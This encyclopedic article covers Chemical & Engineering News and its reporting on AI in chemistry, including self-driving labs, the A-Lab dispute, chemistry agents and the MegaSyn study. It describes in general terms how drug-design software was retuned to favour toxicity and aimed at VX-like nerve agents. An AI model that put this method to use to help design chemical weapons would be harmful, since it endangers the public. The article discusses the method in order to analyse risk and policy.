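# Chemical &amp; Engineering News on artificial intelligence in chemistry and its misuse

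## The magazine, its publisher and the technology it reports on

Chemical & Engineering News, or C&EN, is the news magazine of the American Chemical Society (ACS), a scientific society founded in 1876. Its reporters cover chemistry research, the chemical and drug industries, science policy, laboratory safety and careers. Chemists help build artificial intelligence (AI) tools for designing and making molecules, and some of these tools could also help someone make a chemical weapon. C&EN is one of the places where chemists read about both uses.

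The magazine began as a supplement to the ACS journal Industrial & Engineering Chemistry. The ACS published the first "news edition" on January 10, 1923, and continued it twice a month, according to the Center for Research Libraries' catalog record, *Industrial & engineering chemistry*. The present title dates from 1942. The National Library of Medicine's record, *Chemical & engineering news*, lists the magazine as weekly from 1970. It went online in 1998.

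C&EN's print magazine is now monthly, but sources disagree about this. Encyclopedia entries give both "weekly" and "monthly", and so does the ACS's own *Who we are* page for C&EN. In the August 2025 issue of C&EN (2025), the editor in chief, Nick Ishmael-Perkins, wrote of "our move to a monthly edition" and introduced a redesign with more room for long features. That issue was number 19 of the year's volume, so the magazine must have appeared more often than monthly in the first part of 2025.

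C&EN now publishes most of its news online rather than in print. ACS Publications, the society's publishing arm, told institutional subscribers in 2026 that the C&EN website carries new stories daily. According to the same notice, issues from 1923 to 2015 remain on the platform that hosts the ACS's journals, while everything from 2016 onward is available only on the C&EN site.

### Who reads it

All ACS members get a weekly email of editors' picks from C&EN, but the magazine itself comes with the society's Premium package, according to C&EN. In 2025, a nonmember in North America paid $355 for a year of printed issues, and an institution paid $921.

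ACS Media Group's *Chemical & Engineering News*, a page for advertisers, lists 94,000 print and electronic subscribers to the magazine. An earlier page from the same sales team, C&EN Media Group's *C&EN's 2025 Editorial Calendar*, listed 101,000, so the count has dropped by about 7%. The American Chemical Society's *2025 ACS Annual Report* puts the society's whole community at more than 260,000 people. If every subscriber belonged to that community, a little over a third of it would take the magazine, but the share is probably lower because outsiders and libraries can subscribe too.

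ACS Media Group adds a "pass-along readership" of 225,000, people who read somebody else's copy, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. For the website, the 2025 calendar claimed over 300,000 visitors a month. ACS Media Group also advertises 16.5 million unique visitors a month, but that figure covers C&EN and the ACS journals together. If the 300,000 figure still holds, C&EN accounts for about 2% of that total.

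ACS Media Group also claims that 96% of readers count C&EN among their most trusted sources. On a single page, it applies that percentage first to the ACS and C&EN jointly, then to C&EN alone. In its *ACS 2027 Media Kit*, 96% is the share of the audience that trusts ACS Media Group. All of these numbers come from people whose job is to sell advertising. The annual report, the natural place for a more sober count, gives no readership figure for C&EN.

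### Who controls what

Ishmael-Perkins runs the newsroom. Knowledgespeak reported in *Nick Ishmael-Perkins joins Chemical & Engineering News as its next editor-in-chief* that the ACS announced his appointment near the end of C&EN's centennial year. His predecessor, Mohammed Yahia, had died suddenly after joining only that August. The August 2025 masthead lists four reporting desks under Ishmael-Perkins (business, life sciences, physical sciences and policy) with a total of 22 editors and reporters. It lists no desk for computing or AI.

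The publisher is Sharon Jane Chua, and the masthead lists her beside Albert Horvath, the ACS's chief executive. The magazine also has two boards. The content advisory board has 13 outside members, mostly from universities and companies, who serve three-year terms and offer the staff suggestions. The ACS's constitution and bylaws require the other, the editorial board. Its task is to review C&EN's editorial performance regularly and to connect the newsroom with the ACS's board of directors and its members. Three of its seven seats go to the president of the ACS, the chair of the ACS board of directors and the chair of the society's publications committee, who also chairs the editorial board and appoints the other four members. In 2025 one of those four, Manuel Guzman, came from CAS, the ACS division that sells chemical databases.

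The society's top elected officers therefore help to judge the magazine's work, but C&EN does not describe either board as having the power to approve articles. The magazine states that it "remains editorially independent of ACS" and that the views it publishes are not the society's unless expressly labelled as such. A staff-led ethics committee is responsible for preventing outside influence.

That independence has been contested. In 2021 the ACS moved C&EN out of its Publications Division, which earns revenue, and into a new Communications Division, which also issued the society's press releases, citing the magazine's finances as one reason. The fullest inside account is an editorial by the interim editor in chief, which Stuart (2023), in *A new home for C&EN in the ACS Publications Division*, forwarded to a mailing list for chemical safety specialists. C&EN's journalists equated the new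 division with public relations, and several experienced ones left. In December 2022 the ACS dismissed the editor in chief and an executive editor in a reorganization meant to increase coverage of the society itself, and more staff quit.

Twelve current and former members of the magazine's boards protested in an open letter that editorial independence "has been revoked", according to *Board members' open letter warns of 'detrimental changes' after restructure at C&EN*, a report in Chemistry World, the magazine of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry. They objected partly because C&EN's publisher, Susan Morrissey, was also the ACS's vice president of communications. Thomas Connelly, then the ACS's chief executive, replied that the society remained fully committed to protecting the magazine's independence and that the reorganization did not affect its journalism. Chemistry World named no story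 that the ACS had changed or stopped, and the interim editor said only that the move could have compromised independence "if not in fact, then certainly in perception."

Horvath took over from Connelly in January 2023 and announced on February 10 that C&EN would return to the Publications Division, where it remains. The magazine had been in the Communications Division throughout 2022, the year of the MegaSyn study, in which researchers used drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules.

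### The newsroom, BrandLab and CAS

Some of what appears under the C&EN name is advertising. C&EN BrandLab is a studio that writes articles, email series and other material for paying clients, mostly chemical, drug and instrument companies. This is native advertising, in which a sponsor pays for something that reads like a magazine feature. The studio officially opened on May 1, evidently in 2017, since Knowledgespeak reports that Rajendrani Mukhopadhyay returned to the ACS that year to run it as its first executive editor. An early campaign for the chemical company Chemours, on the future of chemistry, ran for nine months across print, web, newsletters and social media. C&EN Media Group's *C&EN Launches the C&EN BrandLab* also names CAS, which is also part of the ACS, among the first clients.

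The ACS set up BrandLab as "an internal autonomous unit" with its own editorial team, according to Knowledgespeak's *ACS' Publications Division forms C&EN BrandLab, a custom content studio*. Under C&EN's policy, the magazine's own editorial staff take no part in reporting or writing anything for a third party, and readers should be able to see where such material comes from. The 2025 masthead lists five BrandLab staff under a separate heading.

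A hurried reader could still confuse the two. BrandLab's people have titles such as "executive editor" and "senior editor", just as the journalists do, and several hold doctorates in science. But the measure of success is different. ACS Media Group's *Custom Content Studio*, which uses the unit's newer name, ACS BrandLab, offers clients guaranteed "leads and impressions", meaning contact details of possible buyers and the number of times people see the material. One of its examples, an email series on how a data-management firm's tools connect with AI, brought in more than 900 leads.

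In a middle category, companies can sponsor topics that C&EN's own journalists write about. The advertiser pays to have its name near the article, whereas a BrandLab client orders the article itself.

CAS, the American Chemical Society's division for scientific information, sells access to collections of chemical data. The society's *Fast Facts about ACS* says these include more than 290 million substances and more than 150 million reactions. Chemists can use CAS SciFinder, the division's main search product, to look up whether anyone has already made a certain compound, and how. The society reports that CAS added AI to several products in 2025. SciFinder gained a question-and-answer interface and automatic summaries, and CAS BioFinder, another search tool, gained an AI search that answers direct questions with supporting evidence.

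The society as a whole took in $833.9 million in 2025 and spent $793.4 million. It credits the surplus partly to growth in its "information services divisions", but doesn't say how much came from CAS or C&EN. C&EN's owner therefore has a commercial interest in AI, which the magazine's journalists cover.

### The technology and the treaty

Six terms come up again and again in this coverage.

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions. After training on the measured water solubility of a few thousand compounds, it can estimate the solubility of a compound that nobody has made yet. The estimate tends to be less accurate when the new compound is less like the ones in the training data.

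A generative model is a machine learning model that generates new items, such as molecules, text or images. A chemist looking for a painkiller might use one to generate thousands of structures, use a second model to score each for predicted potency and toxicity, and steer the next round toward structures like those that scored best. The result is only a list of structures, and chemists still have to find out whether a laboratory can make them and whether the predictions were right.

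In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. To improve the yield of a known reaction, for example, the software picks a temperature and a catalyst, a robot mixes and heats the ingredients, an instrument measures the product, and the software uses that measurement to pick the next conditions.

A chemistry agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to chemical software or robots so that it can plan and carry out tasks. If someone asked in plain English for a batch of aspirin, an agent could look up a synthesis, check which ingredients are in stock and write the instructions for a robot. An agent can run a self-driving laboratory, but many such laboratories work without a language model.

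Research and tools are dual use if they serve peaceful purposes but can also be used for harm. Phosgene is the textbook example in chemistry. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories use it today to make polycarbonate plastic. Software can also be dual use, since a model that predicts toxicity can help a chemist avoid poisons or find them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees it. The treaty has lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection, but the ban depends on purpose. Chlorine is on none of the lists and is legal for disinfecting water, but using it to gas people violates the treaty. Making a toxic molecule newly proposed by a generative model would also violate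 the treaty if it were meant as a weapon, whether or not a list covers it. A list might already cover it, because some entries take in whole families of related compounds, including members that nobody has made.

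## How C&EN has reported machine learning, self-driving laboratories and chemistry agents

### 2018: "Is machine learning overhyped?"

In August 2018 C&EN published *Is machine learning overhyped?*, a five-page article by Lemonick that drew on dozens of conversations with chemists. Lemonick began by remarking that any ten chemists would give ten different answers to the title's question.

The feature described two opposing worries about machine learning, and both appear in *Chemists weigh in on machine learning* (2018), a forum post that reproduces long passages of the feature. George Schatz, a physical chemist at Northwestern University, said that if the method was worth less than people claimed, "people end up wasting time and effort" testing it. A group could spend money and laboratory time on it and still not solve its original problem. But if machine learning really was the future, chemists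 who ignored it risked falling behind their peers.

C&EN explained machine learning by asking whether an algorithm, given a list of 100 metal alloys and their melting points, could predict the melting point of an alloy not on the list, perhaps one that nobody has made. George Dahl, a computer scientist at Google, told the magazine that this was no magic: "Machine learning is nonlinear regression."

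Regression means fitting a formula to data. For each alloy, the software has a description x (say, the share of each metal) and a measured melting point y. It adjusts the numbers θ in a formula f to make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − f(x; θ))², as small as it can, then applies the formula to a new alloy. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, so it can follow complicated patterns, but with only 100 alloys it may also fit chance variations in the data and then predict badly. Dahl's description suits prediction better than it suits generative models, which output a new structure rather than a single number.

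Other chemists in the feature worried that exaggeration would harm the field. Nuno Maulide, an organic chemist at the University of Vienna, wanted "the most brilliant minds" to feel drawn to machine learning, and C&EN warned that funders and scientists might give up on it if it didn't deliver what had been promised. The chemist Bartosz Grzybowski didn't blame colleagues for using the buzzword to win readers or money. "Impact factor is god," he said, referring to the citation score scientists use to rank journals. He expected useful tools to remain after the hype faded, as they had with combinatorial chemistry, a fashion for making large families of related compounds at once. Another interviewee, Matt Toussant, thought machine learning was near its peak of hype and would soon enter a "valley of disillusionment", then recover.

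C&EN concluded that nobody could answer the headline's question without hindsight. Events so far favor the chemists who learned to use machine learning, and there is little sign of the slump that Toussant expected. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) connects the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry to neural networks and their success in predicting protein structures. Schatz's warning still applies to individual projects, though. Oh and colleagues caution that predictions may be unreliable when training data are scarce or biased, as they usually are when a laboratory starts on a new problem.

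The magazine also ran a poll. *Science in the age of machine learning* (2018), a scientist's blog post about the feature, cites the finding that 30% of respondents used machine learning regularly in their work. *Exploring Novel Biologically-Relevant Chemical Space Through Artificial Intelligence* (Duncan, Rudnicki and colleagues, 2020) reports that most respondents called AI "overhyped". Neither source gives the number of respondents or explains how C&EN recruited them, so the figures are weak evidence about chemists in general. People with strong opinions about machine learning were probably more likely to reply.

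Even taken at face value, the two results don't show how many regular users saw hype. If 30% were regular users, the majority who saw hype could have included most of them or none. The 30% may also be too low. The blog post's author took from the feature that QSAR models, which chemists use to predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure, had always relied on machine learning. A chemist who ran such models every week might not have thought of them as machine learning.

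Duncan and colleagues, who worked at the US National Institutes of Health on a program to automate drug discovery, gave more specific reasons for caution than "hype". Chemists seldom publish failed reactions, so a model learns mostly from successes and has little data on what won't work. Many chemists saw the models as black boxes whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. Software that plans syntheses also tends to favor reactions that are common in the literature. Chemists then use and publish those reactions more, which leads the next version of the software to favor them even more. Researchers had also only just begun to propose standard tests for comparing models, a problem C&EN returned to seven years after its feature.

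### 2021: "The lab of the future is now"

By 2021 the magazine's headlines had become more confident. C&EN devoted its second-quarter Discovery Report, a themed collection of articles, to AI in materials research. The collection included "The lab of the future is now". Acceleration Consortium's *The lab of the future is now* (2021), a notice on a University of Toronto site, dates an article with that headline to March 28.

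According to C&EN's summary of the article, AI had been making gradual inroads into drug and materials discovery for years and was "suddenly appearing in a new light". Universities and companies were demonstrating self-driving laboratories. Proponents argued that scientists would keep ultimate control, and chemical and drug firms were taking "a serious look". The magazine attributed the optimism to proponents, and the subheading said only that the demonstrations "may herald" a new world. But the summary mentions no skeptic, whereas the 2018 feature built its whole argument around the disagreement.

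The summary survives in Chemspeed's *The lab of the future is now* (2021), a web page that reprints it, calls the article inspiring, and then links to the company's own synthesis robots. This shows how easily a supplier could use C&EN's reporting as sales material without paying BrandLab to write any, though it is not evidence that Chemspeed influenced the article.

The 2021 headline about the laboratory of the future was right that self-driving laboratories existed, but they were only a few years old and most chemists still worked by hand. Oh and colleagues date these laboratories to the late 2010s. They trace robotic screening in drug research to the 1980s and systems that joined synthesis, purification and measurement to the early 2000s.

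Kebotix, a company that the Discovery Report profiled, shows how the loop works. Its chief executive, Jill Becker, complained that discovery was too slow because researchers tested so few of their ideas. MIT Technology Review's *A robot scientist will dream up new materials to advance computing* describes the company's procedure:

1. Researchers give a neural network models of molecules that already have the properties they want.
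2. The network learns the statistical pattern those molecules share and generates new ones that fit it.
3. A second network throws out designs that stray too far from the originals, because these are likely to be useless.
4. A robotic system tests the remaining structures.
5. The results go back into the machine learning software, which uses them to get closer to the desired properties in the next round.

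The filter in the third step keeps the robots from testing molecules too unfamiliar for reliable predictions, but it also discards any good ones among them. A company that wants a slightly better version of a known material can filter strictly, while one looking for a new kind of material has to filter less strictly and accept more failures.

Many self-driving laboratories choose the next experiment with a method called Bayesian optimization. For each untested experiment, the software estimates a result, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. One common rule is to run the experiment with the highest value of μ + κσ, where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose that one set of conditions has a predicted yield of 70%, give or take 2 points, and another has 62%, give or take 15. With κ = 1, the scores are 72 and 77, so the robot tries the second. The yield may be poor, but the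 software will learn more than it would from confirming the 70%.

People still decide what counts as a good result and which ingredients the robot may use, so in that sense the proponents in C&EN's article were right about control. But a scientist can make those decisions and still fail to notice that the machine's analysis of its results is wrong, as critics said happened at A-Lab.

### 2023: A-Lab and the question of what is new

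A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic solids by mixing powders and heating them. Its team published a paper at the end of November 2023. Chemistry World reported that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted, a success rate of 71%. That is about 357 experiments, or roughly six for each target. The researchers thought that modest changes to the software would raise the success rate.

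Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, wrote on X that the paper had "very serious problems". Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. They and their coauthors released a preprint in January 2024 and published the final version in *PRX Energy* on March 7. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

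Chemists identify a powder by shining X-rays through it and recording a pattern of peaks, which depends on how the atoms are arranged in the crystal. They then adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called refinement. A-Lab's software did this automatically, and the critics judged its refinements unreliable.

They also objected to the predictions themselves. The computed targets gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real solids, similar elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version may be a material chemists already know. A robot can therefore mix the right elements in the right proportions and get a clean product that isn't new.

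Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, responded with further evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, and said that the paper's purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defense of the robots, which did mix, heat and measure for 17 days, but it doesn't show that the materials were new. The critics have the better case about how the atoms are arranged, which evidence of the right composition can't settle.

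It is unclear whether C&EN reported A-Lab's results or the criticism of them. Its British counterpart, Chemistry World, used the dispute to raise a wider question in *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* Palgrave granted that AI had made "big advances" but thought people tended to feel that it had to change everything "right now". Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who runs a group that does chemistry with autonomous robots, also thought that hype had somewhat taken over and that it was time to pause.

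A-Lab continued to operate, and in June 2026 Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* described a new furnace system that will monitor a synthesis moment by moment. Until now the researchers have known only what went into the furnace and what came out. A record of the steps in between should help them work out why a recipe failed, though someone will still have to check whether a successful product is new.

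### Chemistry agents and C&EN's return to the hype question

A-Lab's robots carried out a program that specialists had built for one kind of chemistry. Two chemistry agents from 2023, Coscientist and ChemCrow, took requests in ordinary English.

Coscientist came out of Carnegie Mellon University, which was planning a $50 million laboratory that scientists would control remotely through code. Its creator told Scientific American that the idea "came from a worry" that chemists and biologists wouldn't use it. He joked that organic chemists in particular see the laboratory as a kingdom where nobody may trespass. A language model could do some of the unfamiliar work by planning an experiment and writing the code for the machines. *From large language models to AI agents in energy materials research* describes Coscientist as joining language model planners to robotic control, so that results can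 inform the next experiment.

ChemCrow relied more on software tools. The model wrote out a step of reasoning, chose a tool, read the result and then reasoned again. The tools made up for a weakness of language models, which can write fluently about a molecule but get its properties wrong. The system also raised concerns about misuse.

Chemists and companies quickly built on both ideas. *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) called language models powerful tools for designing molecules and improving syntheses. Edison Scientific's *Molecules* introduces an agent, first released in May 2025, that builds on ChemCrow and has more than 30 chemistry tools. Julia Robinson reported in Chemistry World that several teams released agents for computational chemistry in 2025, hoping to open a specialist field to any interested researcher.

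That May, C&EN published a more guarded article, which MIT's *A guide to navigating AI chemistry hype* (2025) summarizes under the same title. The magazine interviewed Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a materials scientist at MIT, who said that papers based only on data from language models such as ChatGPT "don't feel like science". He cited doubts about reproducibility, a lack of benchmarks and the need to test results in the real world.

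The headline used the word "hype", as in 2018, but the objection had changed. Schatz had worried that chemists would waste effort on a tool that didn't work, while Gómez-Bombarelli was concerned about papers in which nobody had checked whether it worked. Eight months later, Oh and colleagues gave similar reasons for caution in an ACS research journal. Language models can produce plausible errors, and their answers vary at random, so the same question may get different answers. A chemist can't reproduce a chatbot's answer as confidently as a measurement on the same sample unless the paper records the exact model and settings.

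In 2026, AI systems ran real chemistry experiments. Molecule.one, a company with offices in Warsaw and San Francisco, has a platform called Maria that combines chemistry models with an automated laboratory, which runs large numbers of reactions at the scale of microliters, or millionths of a liter. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Maria chose a research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments. OpenAI announced the result on June 17, 2026.

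The two systems had improved the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. The ring starts out attached to a group containing boron. In a common side reaction, oxidation removes the boron before the coupling can happen, wasting the ingredient. Adding the compound TEMPO reduced that loss and made the reaction work for a wider range of starting materials. Medicinal chemists often need these bonds, so the improvement is useful, but the reaction itself was not new.

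In the work with Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 and Maria devised and validated a new process in 31 days. It starts from two common kinds of ingredient, amines and aldehydes, which chemists have long known how to join through a nitrogen atom. The new process makes that link, then removes the nitrogen so that the carbon atoms on either side bond directly to each other. Both stages happen in one vessel, so the chemist does not have to isolate and purify the intermediate product. Molecule.one published its account on November 27, 2026.

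"New" also needs a definition in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, which reports that most of the resulting structures have no exact match in two large commercial catalogs of compounds. This is a weaker test than a search of everything chemists have published, and a near match might serve a drug company just as well. But the main advance is the process, which doesn't depend on every product being unfamiliar. That puts the work in a stronger position than A-Lab's paper, whose central result was a list of new materials.

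General-purpose models may not be enough for this kind of work. In October 2026 Molecule.one reported that Maria predicted reaction outcomes up to three times as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That figure comes from the most favorable comparison, and the company sells Maria. Still, some advantage is plausible, because Maria's laboratory generates its own reaction data, and in 2020 Duncan and colleagues described a shortage of good data as one of the main obstacles.

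As with A-Lab, it is unclear whether C&EN has covered either result. CAS, the database business of C&EN's publisher, announced a drug discovery collaboration with Molecule.one in August 2023, so any C&EN coverage would be about a partner of that business.

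## The MegaSyn study and C&EN's treatment of chemical weapons risk

MegaSyn, like A-Lab and Maria, was built to find useful substances. It is drug design software from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina. In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse drug discovery AI. The talk was for a meeting the laboratory holds every two years, where scientists and disarmament specialists discuss how new chemistry and biology could affect the weapons treaties.

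Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, normally used toxicity predictions to avoid harmful molecules. They said it had never occurred to them that anyone might use their software to look for harmful molecules.

### The experiment

MegaSyn is a generative model that normally scores molecules higher for their predicted effect on a disease and lower for predicted toxicity. For the Swiss talk, the team changed the scoring to favor toxicity and steered the search toward compounds resembling VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made. In under six hours, the software listed 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold. These included VX and other known nerve agents, none of which were in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than VX.

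Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins (2022) described the work in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Filippa Lentzos is a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi is at Spiez Laboratory.

A 2015 Mac was powerful enough for the team's work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina told Chemistry World that he left the search running overnight and came back to thousands of molecules. He found it surreal that the job felt so ordinary. The company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same protein as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

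Nobody made any of the molecules or checked whether a chemist could. Their toxicity was only predicted, and there is reason to doubt the most alarming predictions because the new molecules were quite unlike the compounds the toxicity model was trained on. Urbina accepted that there would be false positives.

The reappearance of VX is better evidence, because VX is known to be lethal. It shows that the search could reach a dangerous group of compounds without being given examples of them. But the team had aimed the search at compounds like VX, so finding it is less surprising than it sounds. It is also little help in estimating how many of the new molecules are as poisonous as the model predicted.

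Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

### The safeguards, and a request to the ACS

Urbina and colleagues wanted developers to keep powerful models on their own computers and let outsiders use them through an interface. A developer could then vet users, limit how many molecules each could generate, and refuse some requests. Urbina's team promised to restrict any public version of MegaSyn this way. They also suggested a hotline for reporting people who design toxic molecules without a medical purpose, a code of conduct for companies, and ethics training for computing students as well as chemists.

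These measures would work better for future software than for existing software. The authors acknowledged that programs similar to theirs were freely available, and a developer can't put an interface around a copy someone has already downloaded. Vetting could still matter if later models become much better than the free ones.

The authors also named the ACS, C&EN's publisher, as one of the societies that should bring industry, universities and policymakers together to discuss the problem. A century earlier, in the debate over gas warfare that followed the First World War, the ACS repeatedly urged its members to lobby in defense of chemical warfare, according to *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an Asimov Press essay by Chris Bassil, a medical and doctoral student. Some chemists at the time argued that gas could disable soldiers rather than kill them. Bassil's essay, which is about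 AI and the double nature of drugs and poisons, is weak evidence for such a serious charge because it gives no dates or details of the society's appeals. It also doesn't show how many members took part or whether they changed any government's policy.

### What readers learned from the press

It is unclear whether C&EN reported the MegaSyn study in 2022 or, if it did, what headline it used, which experts it chose and what advice it gave chemists. It is also unclear whether or how the magazine covered AI and chemical weapons from 2023 to 2026, including language models, the OPCW's work and the AI companies' safeguards. This uncertainty does not show that the magazine ignored the subject.

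Chemists could have read about the study elsewhere. Chemistry World covered it, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug discovery companies.

Scientific American gave its general readers a fairly careful account, with "might" in the headline and quotes from four outside experts. Alex MacKerell of the University of Maryland explained how such software scores molecules, and Wolpe addressed the ethics. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, doubted that the result meant much in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating possible poisons so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The article also reported that the authors had briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

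C&EN's presentation was less precise than its reporting. The subheading referred to the ease of generating "toxic molecules", but the software had generated only structures predicted to be toxic. The illustration was a biohazard symbol, and parts of the text discussed bioweapons, although VX is a chemical nerve agent. A small amount of a virus may be enough to start an outbreak because it can multiply and spread from person to person, whereas an attacker using a nerve agent has to make and deliver the full amount.

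The confusion persisted in 2026, when MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") put the 40,000 molecules in its headline. Its summary adds, though, that many scientists consider current measures sufficient.

Bassil was harsher on other outlets, accusing Vice, The Verge and the Financial Times of running "doomsday headlines". He also asked how many future medicines might be among the 40,000 molecules, since doctors developed early cancer drugs from what they learned about mustard gas. It's a fair question, but the team had selected these molecules for predicted toxicity, so the list is an unpromising place to look for medicines.

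Lisa Jarvis, C&EN's former executive editor, wrote the commentary with the closest link to the magazine. Her column for Bloomberg Opinion, which The Japan Times also published, gave her own view, not C&EN's. Jarvis judged the immediate risk "likely minimal". She reasoned that AI had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs, so it was unlikely to invent new kinds of weapons. Someone would also have to make and test each molecule, because software couldn't predict how it would behave in a human body.

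Her first reason has weakened since 2022. AI systems are now much better at proposing ideas, and they have devised and tested new chemistry, as Gemini 4 and Maria did in 2026. Her second reason still applies, because someone has to make a molecule and find out what it does, even if the idea for it is better.

Jarvis was more concerned about software that plans how to make known weapons, which might suggest ways around the controls on their ingredients. She also mentioned new illicit drugs. One remedy she discussed, suggested by MIT chemical engineer Connor Coley, was to let people use some models without giving them the code to alter.

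### Does anyone need a new poison?

Jarvis quoted the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for Science, on the most common objection to the study. Lowe doubted that anyone needs a new compound "to wreak havoc", because sarin and VX already exist. A new molecule would take an attacker more work and might be less useful than existing ones.

In April 2022 von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, worked this objection out in detail. He agreed with the authors that drug design software is open to misuse, and thought anyone in the field already knew that a model built to avoid toxicity could also seek it. But he put the chance of an AI-designed agent becoming a practical threat at "very, very low", for several reasons:

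- The software doesn't reliably show whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. Promising drugs often fail for this reason.
- Toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. It also has to stay stable for long enough and behave in a suitable way after release.
- Existing agents are lethal enough, and using a known one makes it easier for a government to deny responsibility.
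- A new nerve agent would not necessarily escape detection, and existing antidotes should work against it because they counter the same effect in the body.

He therefore opposed new regulation, arguing that a capable government would get around the rules while the many chemists who use such software for medicine would have to follow them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation could be premature, because past weapons programs had repeatedly found that something possible in theory didn't work in practice, and nobody had shown that this technology could readily help to make a weapon. But for the molecules on MegaSyn's list, the most direct proof would require making and testing them, which the team rightly refused to do. So policymakers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether AI helps people with harmless tasks that need similar skills.

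Urbina and colleagues had answered some of these points in advance. They granted that making a dangerous substance still took expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but argued that machine learning lowered the barrier and that other technologies were lowering it further. Software for planning syntheses was improving, they said, and might find routes that avoid the ingredients governments watch. Companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks, and automated laboratories might eventually combine design, production and testing in one loop. Von Csefalvay replied that a weapon made without controlled ingredients would interest an attacker, but that current models didn't help with that.

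Much of the disagreement depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own weapons chemists can already make VX, and restrictions on drug design software would hardly slow it down. Someone without training would struggle as much to make a new molecule as to make VX, so a list of 40,000 candidates is little use to that person either. The critics are right about the list, but their case is weaker against software that helps with the practical work, because that is where an untrained person gets stuck.

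In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, a commentary on the security site War on the Rocks, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complained that nightmare scenarios were taking over policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have a point when officials plan around a danger only because nobody can rule it out. But an estimate of plausibility from 2022 needs revising as the software improves. Urbina and colleagues thought users of their method would need to know how to code, and language models can now write code for people who don't.

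### Chemistry agents and the companies behind them

MegaSyn only produced a file, whereas a chemistry agent can direct a robot, which brings it much closer to the practical help that would matter to an untrained attacker. Coscientist's developers recognized this in 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the team led by Gabe Gomes examined whether someone could get the agent to make hazardous chemicals or controlled substances, and published the results with the main paper. Gomes believed that the benefits of AI in science far outweighed the harms, but said developers had a responsibility to provide fail-safes.

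An agent is safer than a downloaded design program in one respect, because it needs ingredients and equipment to make anything, and the staff of the laboratory that owns them can decide what to stock and which requests to approve. If the language model doesn't refuse a dangerous request, the staff still can. This protection works only if people check, and it doesn't help if the user follows the agent's advice in their own laboratory.

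For that reason, general-purpose models matter too, including those with no robot attached. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced stricter protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a precaution. Its tests had not shown that the model could enable someone to build such a weapon, but the model had improved enough that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training. Help could make the biggest difference to these people, and von Csefalvay's argument about determined governments leaves them out.

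Anthropic focused first on biological weapons because it considered their potential consequences especially serious. It also noted that every safety framework from a leading AI company refers to biological risk. Putting biology first is reasonable because a disease can spread on its own, but as a result, protections labeled "chemical and biological" may have been tested less against chemical risks.

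In March 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising for chemical weapons experts, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 for someone to work on how its systems handle information about chemical weapons and explosives. The Jerusalem Post, citing BBC News, reported that applicants needed at least five years of experience in defense against such weapons. The advertisements show that the companies wanted more expertise in this area, but not how well their safeguards work.

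### The OPCW takes up AI

The organization that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention heard about MegaSyn early. Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* that it held a workshop on AI in chemistry with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry in June 2022, and that Ekins was the first invited speaker.

The convention's ban already covers new poisons meant as weapons, but it is hard to enforce when a poison is only a design on somebody's computer and inspectors have no factory to visit or declared chemicals to check. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* cites the rapid development of AI as one reason not to take the treaty's success for granted.

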